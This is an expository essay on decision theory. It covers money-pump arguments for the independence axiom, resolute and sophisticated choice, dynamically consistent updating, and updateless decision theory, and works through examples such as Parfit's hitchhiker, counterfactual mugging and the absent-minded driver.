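Brian Hedden compares the agent's situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Both defect and end up worse off, yet neither need be irrational. Perhaps the agent at the start and the agent at the last node are like two such players. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things, whereas the agent has the same preferences throughout. This reply does not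 seem decisive. The agent's ranking of lotteries never changes, but at the start it favours keeping B at the last node, and at that node it favours A.

Johanna Thoma concludes more generally from this conflict that the two halves of a money-pump argument rely on different aims, and that neither aim alone supports both. Backward induction makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to get the best lottery still open to it. Criticising the agent for missing a better plan makes sense if it aims to do well by the lotteries that were open at the start. Gustafsson sees no problem in holding agents to both standards, which never conflict for an expected utility maximiser. He says that having to fail one of them at the last node is just what it means for an agent's preferences to be irrational. He adds that unexploitability is weaker than the principle Thoma had in mind, which would require the agent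 always to follow the plan it would pick in a direct choice among plans.

The money pump argument is still a policy-level evaluation, since it relies on comparing two plans available at the start. Someone who evaluates choices strictly act by act can admit that the agent pays for what it could have kept, yet deny that this is a fault. Most people will find that denial hard to accept when the loss is certain and the agent foresees it, which is why the argument is persuasive.

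### Stronger and weaker versions of independence

The agent in the running example violates even the weakest version of independence, which forbids preferring A to B while preferring BpC to ApC. The argument so far supports only this version. An agent can satisfy it while preferring A to B and being indifferent between the mixtures, but the independence axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem forbids that combination.

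Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, uses an invented theory to show that the difference matters. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that would be negative. These preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy the weak version. But although a good outcome is better than a neutral one, a lottery with equal chances of a good and a cancelling outcome is worth zero, and so is one with equal chances of a neutral and a cancelling outcome. No one would adopt the theory, but it proves that the weak version and the other three axioms do not together imply expected utility theory.

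Gustafsson extends the pump to other violations by turning them into the kind it already covers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC.

1. Make A slightly worse, to get A⁻, which the agent still prefers to B.
2. By a stochastic dominance principle, ApC is better than A⁻pC, since the two differ only in that one prize is worse.
3. By transitivity, BpC is also better than A⁻pC.

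The agent now prefers A⁻ to B but prefers BpC to A⁻pC, so the pump works against it. The derivation fails if the agent cannot compare ApC with BpC, so the argument requires completeness to rule out that case.

| Version | What it forbids | Further premises |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A ≻ B with BpC ≻ ApC | None |
| For constant outcomes | ApC ≻ BpC with BpD ≻ ApD | A lottery is better than one with the same probabilities and worse prizes |
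| Strong (the axiom) | A ≻ B without ApC ≻ BpC | Completeness, transitivity, stochastic dominance |
| Two-way | Any difference between how the agent ranks A and B and how it ranks ApC and BpC | As for the strong version, and any lottery is better than a soured copy of itself |

Risk-weighted agents satisfy the dominance principles, and Buchak accepts a stronger dominance principle. Completeness and transitivity are more open to dispute, and Gustafsson defends them with separate money pumps.

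The 2020 paper reaches the weak version with no trader and no fee. Gustafsson assumes that, at any node an agent might reach, it should not follow a plan if it prefers another plan available at that node. In the staged tree, this rules out "take A" at the start and "take B" at the choice node, so the agent cannot avoid doing something irrational. The argument's only other premise is preferential invulnerability. But the assumption about plans comes close to requiring that act-level and policy-level evaluation agree, which is the point in dispute. The later argument has more premises, but each is easier to accept.

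### A pump for the Allais choices

On their own, the Allais choices violate neither the weak nor the strong version. They do violate independence for constant outcomes, the requirement that replacing a part common to two lotteries should not reverse the agent's preference between them. Gustafsson adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa to build a separate pump, the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump.

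The agent starts with a ticket whose payoff depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, the agent gets an 11% chance of $1M. On tails, it gets a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing. After the coin lands, a trader will offer a swap for a fee. On heads, the agent can swap for a 10% chance of $5M, and on tails it can swap for $1M for sure. An agent with the Allais preferences accepts either swap if the fee is small enough.

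Before the coin lands, the original ticket gives a 50% chance of $1M, a 5% chance of $5M and a 45% chance of nothing. The chances are the same with both swaps, but the agent pays the fee whichever way the coin lands. If the trader offers at the start to cancel the swaps for a smaller fee, the agent does best to accept. But it could have kept the ticket without paying anything by turning down every offer.

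Suppose an agent has the same risk function g and values $5M 1.25 times as much as $1M. On tails, it values the sure $1M at 1 and the gamble at 0.993. On heads, it values the chance of $5M at 0.066 and the chance of $1M at 0.058. It would therefore pay a fee of 0.005 for either swap, and it would pay 0.002 in advance to avoid the swaps.

Unlike the first pump, this one requires the agent to prefer the ticket minus the small fee to the same chances minus the large fee. Risk aversion gives the agent no reason to prefer otherwise. Gustafsson uses the same argument against people who prefer known chances to unknown ones when betting on draws from an urn.

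### What act-level evaluation keeps and loses

Act-level evaluation has no disadvantage for an expected utility maximiser whose choices nobody predicts. The agent keeps all four axioms as well as separability, dynamic consistency and plan reduction. It never has a reason to pay for a commitment. As the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967, it also never has a reason to avoid free information, because it can always ignore what it learns and choose as it would have without it.

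A sophisticated agent with risk-weighted preferences keeps separability and every axiom except independence, but it may have to pay for a lottery that it would otherwise miss only because of its own later choice.

The agent may also prefer to stay ignorant. Suppose it can choose between A and B either before or after it learns whether it got past the first chance event. If it chooses before, it takes B and gets B′, worth 0.55. If it learns first, it takes A, and from the start that prospect is worth only 0.50. It would therefore give up as much as 0.05 to avoid free information. Bradley and Stefánsson list aversion to information among the standard objections to such preferences, but they argue that it need not be irrational in agents that value chances for their own sake.

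The agent could avoid both costs without changing its ranking of lotteries if it kept B at the last node, as a resolute agent does.

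## Resolute choice: adopting a plan and keeping to it

The sophisticated agent pays in the Independence Money Pump because it expects to swap B for A later. A resolute agent with the same preferences expects to keep B, so it has nothing to pay for. McClennen's procedure has three steps:

1. Work out the lottery that each plan in the tree would produce.
2. Rank these lotteries from the start and adopt the best plan. Don't discard a plan because a later choice in it looks unattractive.
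3. At each later node, do what the plan prescribes, even if another option would have been the choice without it.

In the staged tree, the agent adopts the plan "take B", worth 0.55, and takes B if it gets past the first chance event. In the pump, it refuses to pay, refuses the swap and gets the same 0.55. It also has no reason to avoid free information, because it takes B whether it chooses before or after learning the result of the chance event.

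### Why a later self would cooperate

McClennen has to explain how the agent can bring itself to take B when A looks better. He treats the agent as a series of selves, one for each time it chooses, whose rankings may conflict. In sophisticated choice, each self does the best it can given what the others will do. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 1998) quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as a "cooperative arrangement" between present and future selves. According to Lotito, McClennen expects agents to be resolute when failing to do so would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off.

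In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the philosopher Adrian Piper describes Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. At the start, she values sticking to the diet at 5, the wiring at 4 and giving up at 1. Later, she values sticking to the diet at 3, the wiring at 1 and giving up at 5. She has her jaw wired if she can't rely on herself to keep to the diet. Otherwise, she diets without the wiring, which she prefers to being wired both at the start and later. Piper suggests that relief at escaping the wiring may help her stick to the diet later.

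The options in the money pump have the same order:

| Course of action | Value at the start | Value at the last node |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay, then keep B | 0.55 | 0.917 |
| Pay to block the swap | 0.54 | 0.907 |
| Refuse to pay, then swap B for A | 0.50 | 1 |

A sophisticated agent pays when it has the option, and both selves would be better off if it could rely on itself to keep B. The staged tree has no option to pay, so the sophisticated agent ends up with A, which is what the later self wants. Resolute choice raises the value at the start from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the value at the node from 1 to 0.917. The later self gains nothing, so McClennen's condition isn't met, even though this is the simplest case in which the resolute agent is supposed to take B.

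Timing is a problem even in the pump, because the later self gets the benefit of having been trustworthy before it has to do anything. When the agent reaches the last node, it has already avoided the fee and can still improve its position by taking A. Jaffray argues that cooperation should be easier for selves than for separate people, because parts of one mind can't hide their intentions from each other. That helps to explain why an agent would want to be resolute, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to take B once it is at the node.

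In *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, Jaffray (1999) concedes that a self need not care about branches it can't reach. He suggests that the selves should nevertheless jointly reject any dominated plan, meaning one that another available plan equals or beats in every case and beats in at least one. This rules out paying the fee but not "take A" in the staged tree, since A does better than B when B wins nothing. To justify taking B there, a defender of resolute choice has to give the initial ranking some authority over the later self, whether or not the later self profits.

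### Acting against a preference

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops sounding plausible once someone spells out what happens at the choice node. He identifies six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and argues that none is an adequate response to the money pump.

On the *counter-preferential approach*, which Gustafsson finds in the work of David Gauthier and Buchak, the agent still prefers A at the node but takes B because that was the plan. He considers this irrational because the outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so an agent that prefers A prefers it all things considered. Since the agent at the node is choosing between A and B, it doesn't help to reply that the plan serves the agent's ends because following it is better than never having adopted it.

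Johanna Thoma had already defended such choices in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). Instrumental rationality means taking good means to one's ends, so she first asks which attitudes define an agent's ends. If they include attitudes to lotteries, someone who loves certainty enough could prefer a sure prize to a gamble that would give her something better whatever happened, and we couldn't criticise her choice as a poor means to her ends. Even the rule against choosing dominated options would fail. Critics who object to the agent's paying the fee need that rule, so they have to accept that only attitudes to outcomes define her ends.

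Thoma then argues that, by this standard, an agent need not follow its own preferences between lotteries. Her example is the Cookie Monster, which cares only about how many cookies it eats. It doesn't seem to make a mistake whether it keeps 40 cookies or gives them up for an even chance of 100, because neither option clearly serves its desire for cookies better, though giving up 99 for the same chance would be too extreme. Similarly, an agent that prefers A but takes B hasn't chosen a bad means of getting money, whereas one that pays the fee is certain to be worse off than it could have been. An agent can avoid that loss by acting against its preference at the node.

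She doesn't extend this defence to temptation, where the agent's ranking of the outcomes themselves changes. Resisting temptation would then mean choosing an outcome the agent likes less at that moment. Her argument therefore applies to the staged tree, where McClennen's appeal to mutual benefit fails, but not to Irene's diet, where that appeal is strongest.

Under this argument, resolute choice is permissible but not required. The agent could also avoid the fee by refusing to pay and then swapping B for A. This goes against its preference at the start rather than at the node, and Thoma allows it too. If only outcomes count, the agent has no compelling reason to aim for the plan worth 0.55 instead of the one worth 0.50.

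Gustafsson would reject Thoma's starting point, because he takes preferences over lotteries to be part of what the agent cares about. Buchak's theory fits Thoma's view better, because on it the risk function is part of how an agent pursues its ends. Buchak holds that risk-weighted agents can defend their conduct over time by being either sophisticated or resolute. If so, the risk function alone doesn't determine whether the agent should apply it from the start, which favours B, or at the node, which favours A.

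### Changing the preference or removing the option

McClennen's early descriptions suggest what Gustafsson calls the *revision approach*. When the agent adopts the plan, it changes its preferences so that it will prefer B at the node, and so it never acts against a preference. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the argument, because if the agent can escape exploitation only by acquiring different preferences, the original ones still look irrational.

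Revising one's preferences is also an act that the original tree doesn't contain. If we add it, we can count any utility the agent loses by revising. Suppose revising lowers the agent's utility by 0.02 and the trader charges 0.01. At the start, revising and keeping B is worth 0.53 and paying the trader is worth 0.54, so the agent pays.

On the *constraint approach*, adopting the plan makes A impossible for the agent. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of planning, since people can usually still break their plans. An agent that really can bind itself needs some means of doing so, as Ulysses needed a rope and a crew to tie him to the mast. The binding is another extra act, and we can make it costly too.

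A defender of resolute choice can reply that keeping B requires neither a new preference nor a constraint, because the agent's preference was always over whole plans. At the start, it prefers "take B" to "take A" by 0.55 to 0.50. It still has that preference at the node, and taking B satisfies it. Its preference for A in the outright choice concerns a different problem, in which it hasn't already run a 1/3 risk of getting nothing. Machina takes this view. In a passage that Thoma quotes, he writes that a risk the agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant.

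Thoma calls this standard *initial prospects*. By this standard, the sophisticated agent chooses badly, because its choice at the node doesn't serve its ranking of the original lotteries. She finds the standard intuitively implausible, but notes that it doesn't count against preferences that violate independence.

Gustafsson's objections to revision and constraint don't apply to this reply, because they assume the agent starts out preferring A at the node. But the reply rejects separability outright, and that needs some justification. Suppose two agents with the same preferences each choose between A and B, and only the first has just survived a 1/3 risk of getting nothing. On Machina's view, the first takes B and the second takes A, although their prospects are now identical. This is consistent, but it's hard to see why the past risk should matter to an agent that cares only about how much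 money it ends up with.

### Caring about the plan itself

On the *second-order approach*, the agent may care about something besides money. It still prefers A to B, but a higher-level preference for being steadfast overrides this. Gustafsson objects that the axioms apply to the agent's overall preferences. If steadfastness matters enough to settle the choice, it already belongs in those preferences, so a second level is unnecessary.

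The *fine-grained approach*, which Gustafsson attributes to Machina and to McClennen's later work, includes in each outcome whether the agent kept to its plan. The agent then chooses between "B, having kept to the plan" and "A, having broken it". It can prefer the first while preferring A to B when no plan is involved. Gustafsson argues that such preferences are possible but irrational. In his view, whatever reasons the agent had for adopting the plan, having adopted it gives the agent no further reason at the node. As he acknowledges, this is a substantive claim about what is worth caring about, and a purely formal theory of choice couldn't make it.

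An agent might instead care about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson compares this concern to the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose an agent has given up something it could have kept for free and can now buy it back. If it refuses only because buying it back would complete a money pump, it is basing its present choice on a past loss. Paying for something one can keep for free is irrational, but the agent no longer has that option, so buying the thing back need not be irrational.

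The same preference doesn't help in the Independence Money Pump either. If the agent refuses to pay at the start, the swap at the last node is free, so no choice there would count as being pumped. It would therefore still take A. The agent can foresee this at the start, so it knows that it won't keep B for free, and Gustafsson concludes that it should treat that opportunity as already lost. Robert Nozick has argued that it can be rational to honour sunk costs, and anyone who agrees will find these objections weaker. The fine-grained approach also changes what the original preferences were about, because an agent that cares about keeping to plans doesn't care only about money.

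Under the less demanding *conservative approach*, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This does not help in the running example, because the agent prefers A at the node. It matters for agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent owns one painting and cannot compare it with another. It turns down a free exchange, planning to keep what it has. It is then offered the same exchange for a small fee, and still cannot compare the two options. If it accepts, it has paid for something it could have had for free. A conservative agent keeps its own painting, because that was its plan and it does not prefer to trade.

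Gustafsson replies that nothing would be wrong with accepting the second offer when it comes. The agent had a reason not to plan on paying the fee, since it could have had the same painting without one, but that option is gone. In an online exchange after the book appeared, a reader proposed a policy that would rule out the worse option. Gustafsson again replied that nothing still available dominates the worse option, and that the agent should not be concerned with what it could have chosen earlier. This answer also depends on separability. If past options may affect what is rational now, they could obviously give the agent a reason to avoid a pointless fee.

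### What the agent has to remember

A resolute agent's choice at a node can depend on branches it never reached. Suppose the 1/3 branch of the staged tree paid $1M instead of nothing. "Take A" would then guarantee $1M, worth 1, and "take B" would be worth 0.85. The agent would plan to take A, although the options at the node are unchanged. If the 1/3 branch instead offered a choice between $1M and nothing, the agent would have to know what it would have chosen on that branch to know what to do at the node.

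The decision theorists Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker ask what an agent should take into account when it updates its preferences. We can call updating *committed* if the new preferences depend only on what the agent has learned and the plan it adopted, and *strategic* if they also depend on the other options the agent had.

Expected utility maximisers don't face the question. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, prove that Bayes' rule keeps them to their plans whatever other options they had, and that no other rule does so without taking account of those options. They then consider agents that use a whole set of probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected utility. In their example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent thinks that the chance of red is somewhere between 1/4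 and 5/12. It can bet on black or on red, and in one version of the problem it also wins if the ball is yellow. The lowest expected payoffs, with a prize of 1, are:

| | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays nothing | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Yellow also pays 1 | 7/12 | 2/3 |

The agent plans to bet on black in the first version and on red in the second. Before it bets, it learns that the ball is not yellow, which makes the remaining choice the same in both versions. If the agent updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, the chance of black is between 4/9 and 4/7. A bet on black is then worth at least 4/9, and a bet on red at least 3/7. So the agent bets on black in both versions and abandons its plan in the second.

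To keep to its plan, the agent has to discard some of the distributions. In the first version, it can keep only those that put the chance of black at 1/2 or more, and in the second, only those that put it at 1/2 or less. An agent that settled on exactly 1/2 could use the same beliefs for both. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, which pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red. The agent's original plans are still the best, but to carry them out it must now put the chance of black at 19/36 or more in the first version and at 17/36 or less in the second, so it can no longer use the same beliefs for both.

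They also prove that committed updating isn't enough for these agents. No rule that ignores the other available options can keep the agent to its plan in every problem if its updated preferences must have the same lowest-expected-utility form. This is because the same plan can be best in two different sets of options, yet need different beliefs to support it in each. The agent only needs to consider options that would have given the same results as the plan if the ball had been yellow, and that aren't dominated once it knows the ball is not yellow. If several plans tie for best, a rule can also ignore which of them the agent picked, although it may then have to discard more distributions.

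An agent that updates in this way has to remember the problem it started with, and its beliefs may depend on the options it had as well as on the evidence. Someone who thinks that beliefs should depend only on the evidence will count this against resolute choice. This way of updating is at least practicable, since Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give algorithms for it in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* that they describe as easy to implement.

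### Finding a plan without backward induction

The agent also has to find its best plan. Backward induction, which computer scientists call dynamic programming, doesn't work for a resolute agent, because the best act at one node may depend on what happens elsewhere in the decision tree. The agent could compare every plan directly, but a chance event with twenty possible results and two options after each gives over a million plans.

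Jaffray makes the problem manageable by looking for a good undominated plan instead of the best plan. He assigns a positive weight to each possible course of events and finds the plan with the highest weighted payoff. This plan can't be dominated, and backward induction can find it because the weighted payoffs are added up. Repeating the process with other weights produces a list of candidates, which the agent then judges by its real preferences.

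In *justifiable choice*, each self promises only to avoid acts that belong to no undominated plan. The agent removes those acts from the tree and makes a sophisticated choice among the rest. It never falls for a money pump or pays to avoid information. In the Independence Money Pump, for example, it removes the option to pay, because refusing and keeping B is better in every case. But it still takes A at the last node. This is worth 0.50 by its initial ranking, less than the 0.54 it would have got by paying. In a larger tree, it may even end up with a dominated plan, since acts that each belong to some undominated plan can combine into a dominated one.

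To prevent this, the selves have to choose among complete undominated plans. Jaffray doubts that a self would accept any sacrifice for the sake of such a plan, so he lets each one set a limit on how much value it will give up. In the 1999 paper, Jaffray turns this into a *simple veto process*:

1. Draw up a list of undominated plans.
2. Start with the last choice nodes. At each one, find the most valuable way of continuing that any plan on the list offers.
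3. Veto every plan whose continuation falls short of that value by more than the limit.
4. Work back through the earlier nodes in the same way, then choose the best surviving plan at the start.

In the staged tree, the later self values A at 1 and B at 0.917, so it loses about 0.083 by taking B. If it accepts losses of up to 0.1, it vetoes neither plan, and the agent chooses "take B" at the start. If its limit is 0.05, it vetoes "take B" and the agent ends up with A. With no limit, the agent adopts the plan on the list that it ranks highest at the start, as McClennen recommends. A *strong veto process* saves computation by keeping at most one continuation for each act at a node, but it may discard plans that the simple version would keep.

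Either process can end with every plan on the list vetoed, in which case cooperation has failed. Both can also miss the best plan if it was never on the list. Jaffray offers them as ways for an analyst to help someone decide, and doesn't claim that people reach agreements with themselves this way.

### Resolute agents that satisfy independence

An expected utility maximiser can be resolute too. Its best plan always selects the option it would choose at the node anyway, so it never has to act against its current preferences to keep to the plan. Its behaviour satisfies separability even if it has never adopted separability as a principle.

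Resoluteness concerns how an agent carries out its plans, and doesn't determine how it ranks them. It lets an agent violate independence without paying to control its later choices, but it doesn't cause the violation. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma similarly concludes that maximizing expected utility is one good way to avoid such payments, but not the only one. To tell whether a resolute agent satisfies independence, we have to look at its rankings, for example at whether it prefers both A to B and B′ to A′.

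Even an agent with those preferences may act like an expected utility maximiser if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose it will make the outright choice between A and B twice, with a separate draw each time, and that the utilities of the two results add up. Taking A both times is worth 2. Taking B both times gives a 1/4 chance of 0, a 1/2 chance of 2.75 and a 1/4 chance of 5.5, which is worth 2.75 × (0.6 + 1/7), or about 2.04. No other plan does better, so a resolute agent that considers both choices together takes B twice, while an agent that considers them one at a time takes A twice.

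The difference grows with the number of choices, because wins and losses tend to even out and the value of B per choice approaches its expected utility of 1.375. A resolute agent's caution therefore depends on how much of its future the plan covers. McClennen's instruction to rank the plans at the start doesn't determine when the start is.

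## Updateless decision theory: choosing one policy from the prior

In updateless decision theory, the agent ranks policies by their expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. It picks the highest-ranked policy and does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it has actually made.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation out. Let f be a policy, E a possible course of events, and M(f, E) the prior probability of E if the agent implements f. The expected utility of f is the sum, over every possible E, of

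M(f, E) × U(E).

1. Work out this sum for every possible policy.
2. Let f* be the policy with the highest total.
3. On observing X, do f*(X).

The agent uses X only to look up its act in its policy. The branches that X rules out keep their full weight, whereas an agent that updated by Bayes' rule would drop them and rescale the rest.

The agent still responds to evidence. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent sees the balls drawn one at a time, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red, which is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated would give the same answers. For an expected utility maximiser, the two methods give different answers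 only when the result of an act depends on what the agent does, or would do, elsewhere in the problem.

Resolute choice requires a plan that the agent has adopted. An updateless agent can first learn of a problem when it is half over, work out which policy would have been best from the start, and act on that policy. Gustafsson's remark that having adopted a plan gives an agent no further reason to follow it doesn't affect this agent, because it never appeals to having adopted a plan. His more basic objection, that a choice should depend only on what is still possible, still applies in full. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating such choices as something like cooperation with one's past self. This resembles McClennen's account of resolute choice, except that the past self may never have thought about the problem.

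### Two rooms and two vaccines

The theory grew partly out of a doubt about the independence axiom. In June 2009, Dai published *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world. In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You press C because you want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

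Dai argued that independence lets an agent evaluate each branch of a lottery separately, which makes sense if only one branch is real. In the vaccine example, however, both rooms are real, and whether A is better than B in one room depends on what happens in the other, so "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own. Dai concluded that independence doesn't seem to make sense for this kind of uncertainty.

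The difficulty goes away if each outcome describes what happens in both rooms. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to work. Pressing A or B gives a 1/2 chance that someone is safe, while pressing C makes it certain. An expected utility maximiser presses C without violating independence. As Dai noted, it also never needs a probability of being the original. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* later applied the same approach to other puzzles about copies and observers.

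Vladimir Nesov replied in the post's discussion that an agent should choose a whole strategy instead of individual actions, so that it makes "only one global decision". He also made the stronger claim that independence is only an approximation for ordinary uncertainty too, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other.

Dai's August post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, turned these ideas into a decision procedure. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name "updateless". Dai imagines an AI that knows its own source code and treats the world as a program that runs this code as a subroutine. If a predictor simulates the AI, the same code also runs inside the predictor. So when the AI considers an output, it counts the effects on every part of the world that runs its code or an equivalent, including an earlier prediction.

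This first version chose the best act for the observation at hand, and in 2010 Dai changed it to choose a whole policy. *UDT1.01*, the opening post of a series on making the theory computable, explains why the change was needed. The problem appears if we remove button C and number the rooms. The best policies are then "A in room 1, B in room 2" and the reverse. An agent that considers only its own act has no reason to favour either button, because each is right if the copy presses the other. If both break the tie the same way, they get the same vaccine. If they instead choose a whole policy, and break ties between policies the same way, they get different vaccines.

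### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting behavior will take it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. *UDT1.01* sets the price at $10,000. Once the agent is in the city, it has already been rescued, so paying costs it $10,000 and gains it nothing. An agent that judges each act when the time comes would refuse to pay. The driver predicts this and leaves it in the desert.

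Suppose the rescue is worth $1M to the agent. If the driver is never wrong, the policy of paying is worth $990,000 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. If he is right with probability r, paying is worth r × $990,000 and refusing is worth (1 − r) × $1M, so paying is better whenever r is above about 50.3 per cent.

A resolute agent that sincerely promised to pay would also get the ride. A sophisticated agent would look for a way to bind itself, such as an enforceable contract. But if the driver says nothing about payment and just judges the agent's character, the resolute agent has no plan to keep to, while the updateless agent still pays.

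The updateless agent doesn't pay everyone who predicts it, however. In XOR blackmail, the agent's house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. An honest predictor sends a letter asking for $100 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay. An agent that pays never gets the letter when the house has termites, so it may see paying as a sign that the house is fine. But it gets the letter in the 99 per cent of cases without termites, and its expected loss is 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when the house has termites, and its expected loss is $100, so the updateless agent refuses.

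### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays is alive because of its policy. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a harder case, in which the agent that pays gets nothing in return. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Omega explains all this to the agent and adds that the coin has landed tails.

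Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect. There is no parallel world worth caring about in which the coin landed heads. The agent learned of the game only after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand.

Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, so the updateless agent pays the $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this theory with the two most common ones, causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they are evidence for. Agents following either of those theories refuse to pay on tails, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked them before the toss.

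### Why paying does not violate independence

Let A be keeping the $100 and B handing it over. The agent prefers A to B if nothing else depends on the choice. But it prefers the policy that gives it B half the time to the one that gives it A half the time. This looks like the running example, where the agent prefers A to B but plans to take B.

The difference is in the other branch. Independence compares ApC with BpC, where C is the same in both. In the counterfactual mugging, refusing gives a half chance of A and a half chance of nothing, while paying gives a half chance of B and a half chance of $10,000. There is no common C, so the axiom does not apply to this pair. We can create a common C by making Omega's behaviour on heads independent of the agent's policy. If utility is proportional to money, the policies compare as follows:

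| What Omega does on heads | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives $10,000 only if the agent would pay on tails | $4,950 | $0 |
| Gives $10,000 in any case | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Gives nothing in any case | −$50 | $0 |

The agent refuses in the last two cases, as independence requires.

The staged tree can show the same thing. An expected utility maximiser with the usual utilities, 1 for $1M and 2.75 for $3M, prefers B to A by 1.375 to 1. Suppose a predictor puts $1M on the 1/3 branch if the agent would take A at the choice node, and nothing otherwise. "Take A" now gives $1M for certain, worth 1, and "take B" is worth 2/3 × 1.375 = 0.917. The agent adopts "take A" and takes A at the node, although it would take B if the problem began there. If the amount on the 1/3 branch were fixed, "take B" would be better, by 0.917 to 0.667 at $0 and by 1.25 to 1 at $1M. The risk-weighted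 agent's preferences are a violation because it chooses a plan that conflicts with its preference at the node even though the 1/3 branch is the same under both plans.

The updateless agent gives up separability. It would refuse a simple request for $100, but it pays Omega on tails, even though its remaining options are the same in both cases. It keeps dynamic consistency and plan reduction. This doesn't conflict with Hammond's result, because an agent can satisfy independence without satisfying all three conditions.

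In an ordinary decision tree, an expected utility maximiser can maximise each term of a plan's expected utility separately. Omega prevents this, because the term for heads depends on what the agent does on tails. But the agent still ranks the lotteries that its policies produce by expected utility, so its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Nesov's claim that independence fails for ordinary uncertainty is therefore too strong, at least for this case. The branches affect each other, but independence applies to complete lotteries, which already include those effects.

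The case also bears on the money pump argument. Suppose an expected utility maximiser that chooses act by act hears of the game before the toss, and a trader offers it a $1 device that will force it to pay on tails. It foresees that it would otherwise refuse to pay, so it buys the device and gets a prospect worth $4,949 instead of nothing. It would have had $1 more, however the coin landed, if it had declined the device and paid Omega on tails anyway. The sophisticated agent in Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump is exploited in the same way, but this agent satisfies independence. A defender of the pump can reply that a fair test of preferences should not involve predictors. Even so, paying for a commitment doesn't by itself show that an agent's preferences are at fault, since this agent pays because it chooses act by act.

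### The absent-minded driver

Acts can also interact without a predictor if the agent forgets things. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who leaves a bar at night and has to take the second exit to get home. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, and if he passes both, he must spend the night at a motel.

```
first exit ─┬─ leave ───── dangerous area: 0
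            └─ continue ── second exit ─┬─ leave ───── home: 4

└─ continue ── motel: 1
```

The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. A policy assigns acts to observations, so it has to treat both exits the same way, and no fixed rule gets him home. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1.

He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability q at each exit, he gets home with probability q(1 − q) and ends up at the motel with probability q². The policy is worth

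4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q².

Tossing a coin at each exit (q = 1/2) gives 1.25. The best value is q = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

The driver strictly prefers randomising to either fixed rule, which seems to conflict with independence. An agent that satisfies the axiom never prefers a mixture of two lotteries to both of them, since the expected utility of a mixture lies between theirs. But randomising at each exit does not produce a mixture of the two fixed rules' lotteries:

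| Policy | Dangerous area | Home | Motel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose one of these rules at the bar, "continue" with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Randomise at each exit, continuing with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

The third policy is a true mixture of the two fixed rules, and is worse than always continuing. The fourth is a better lottery because it gives the driver a chance of getting home, which neither fixed rule does. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They prove that randomising at each choice can beat every fixed rule only if the agent may face the same choice twice in one course of events without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

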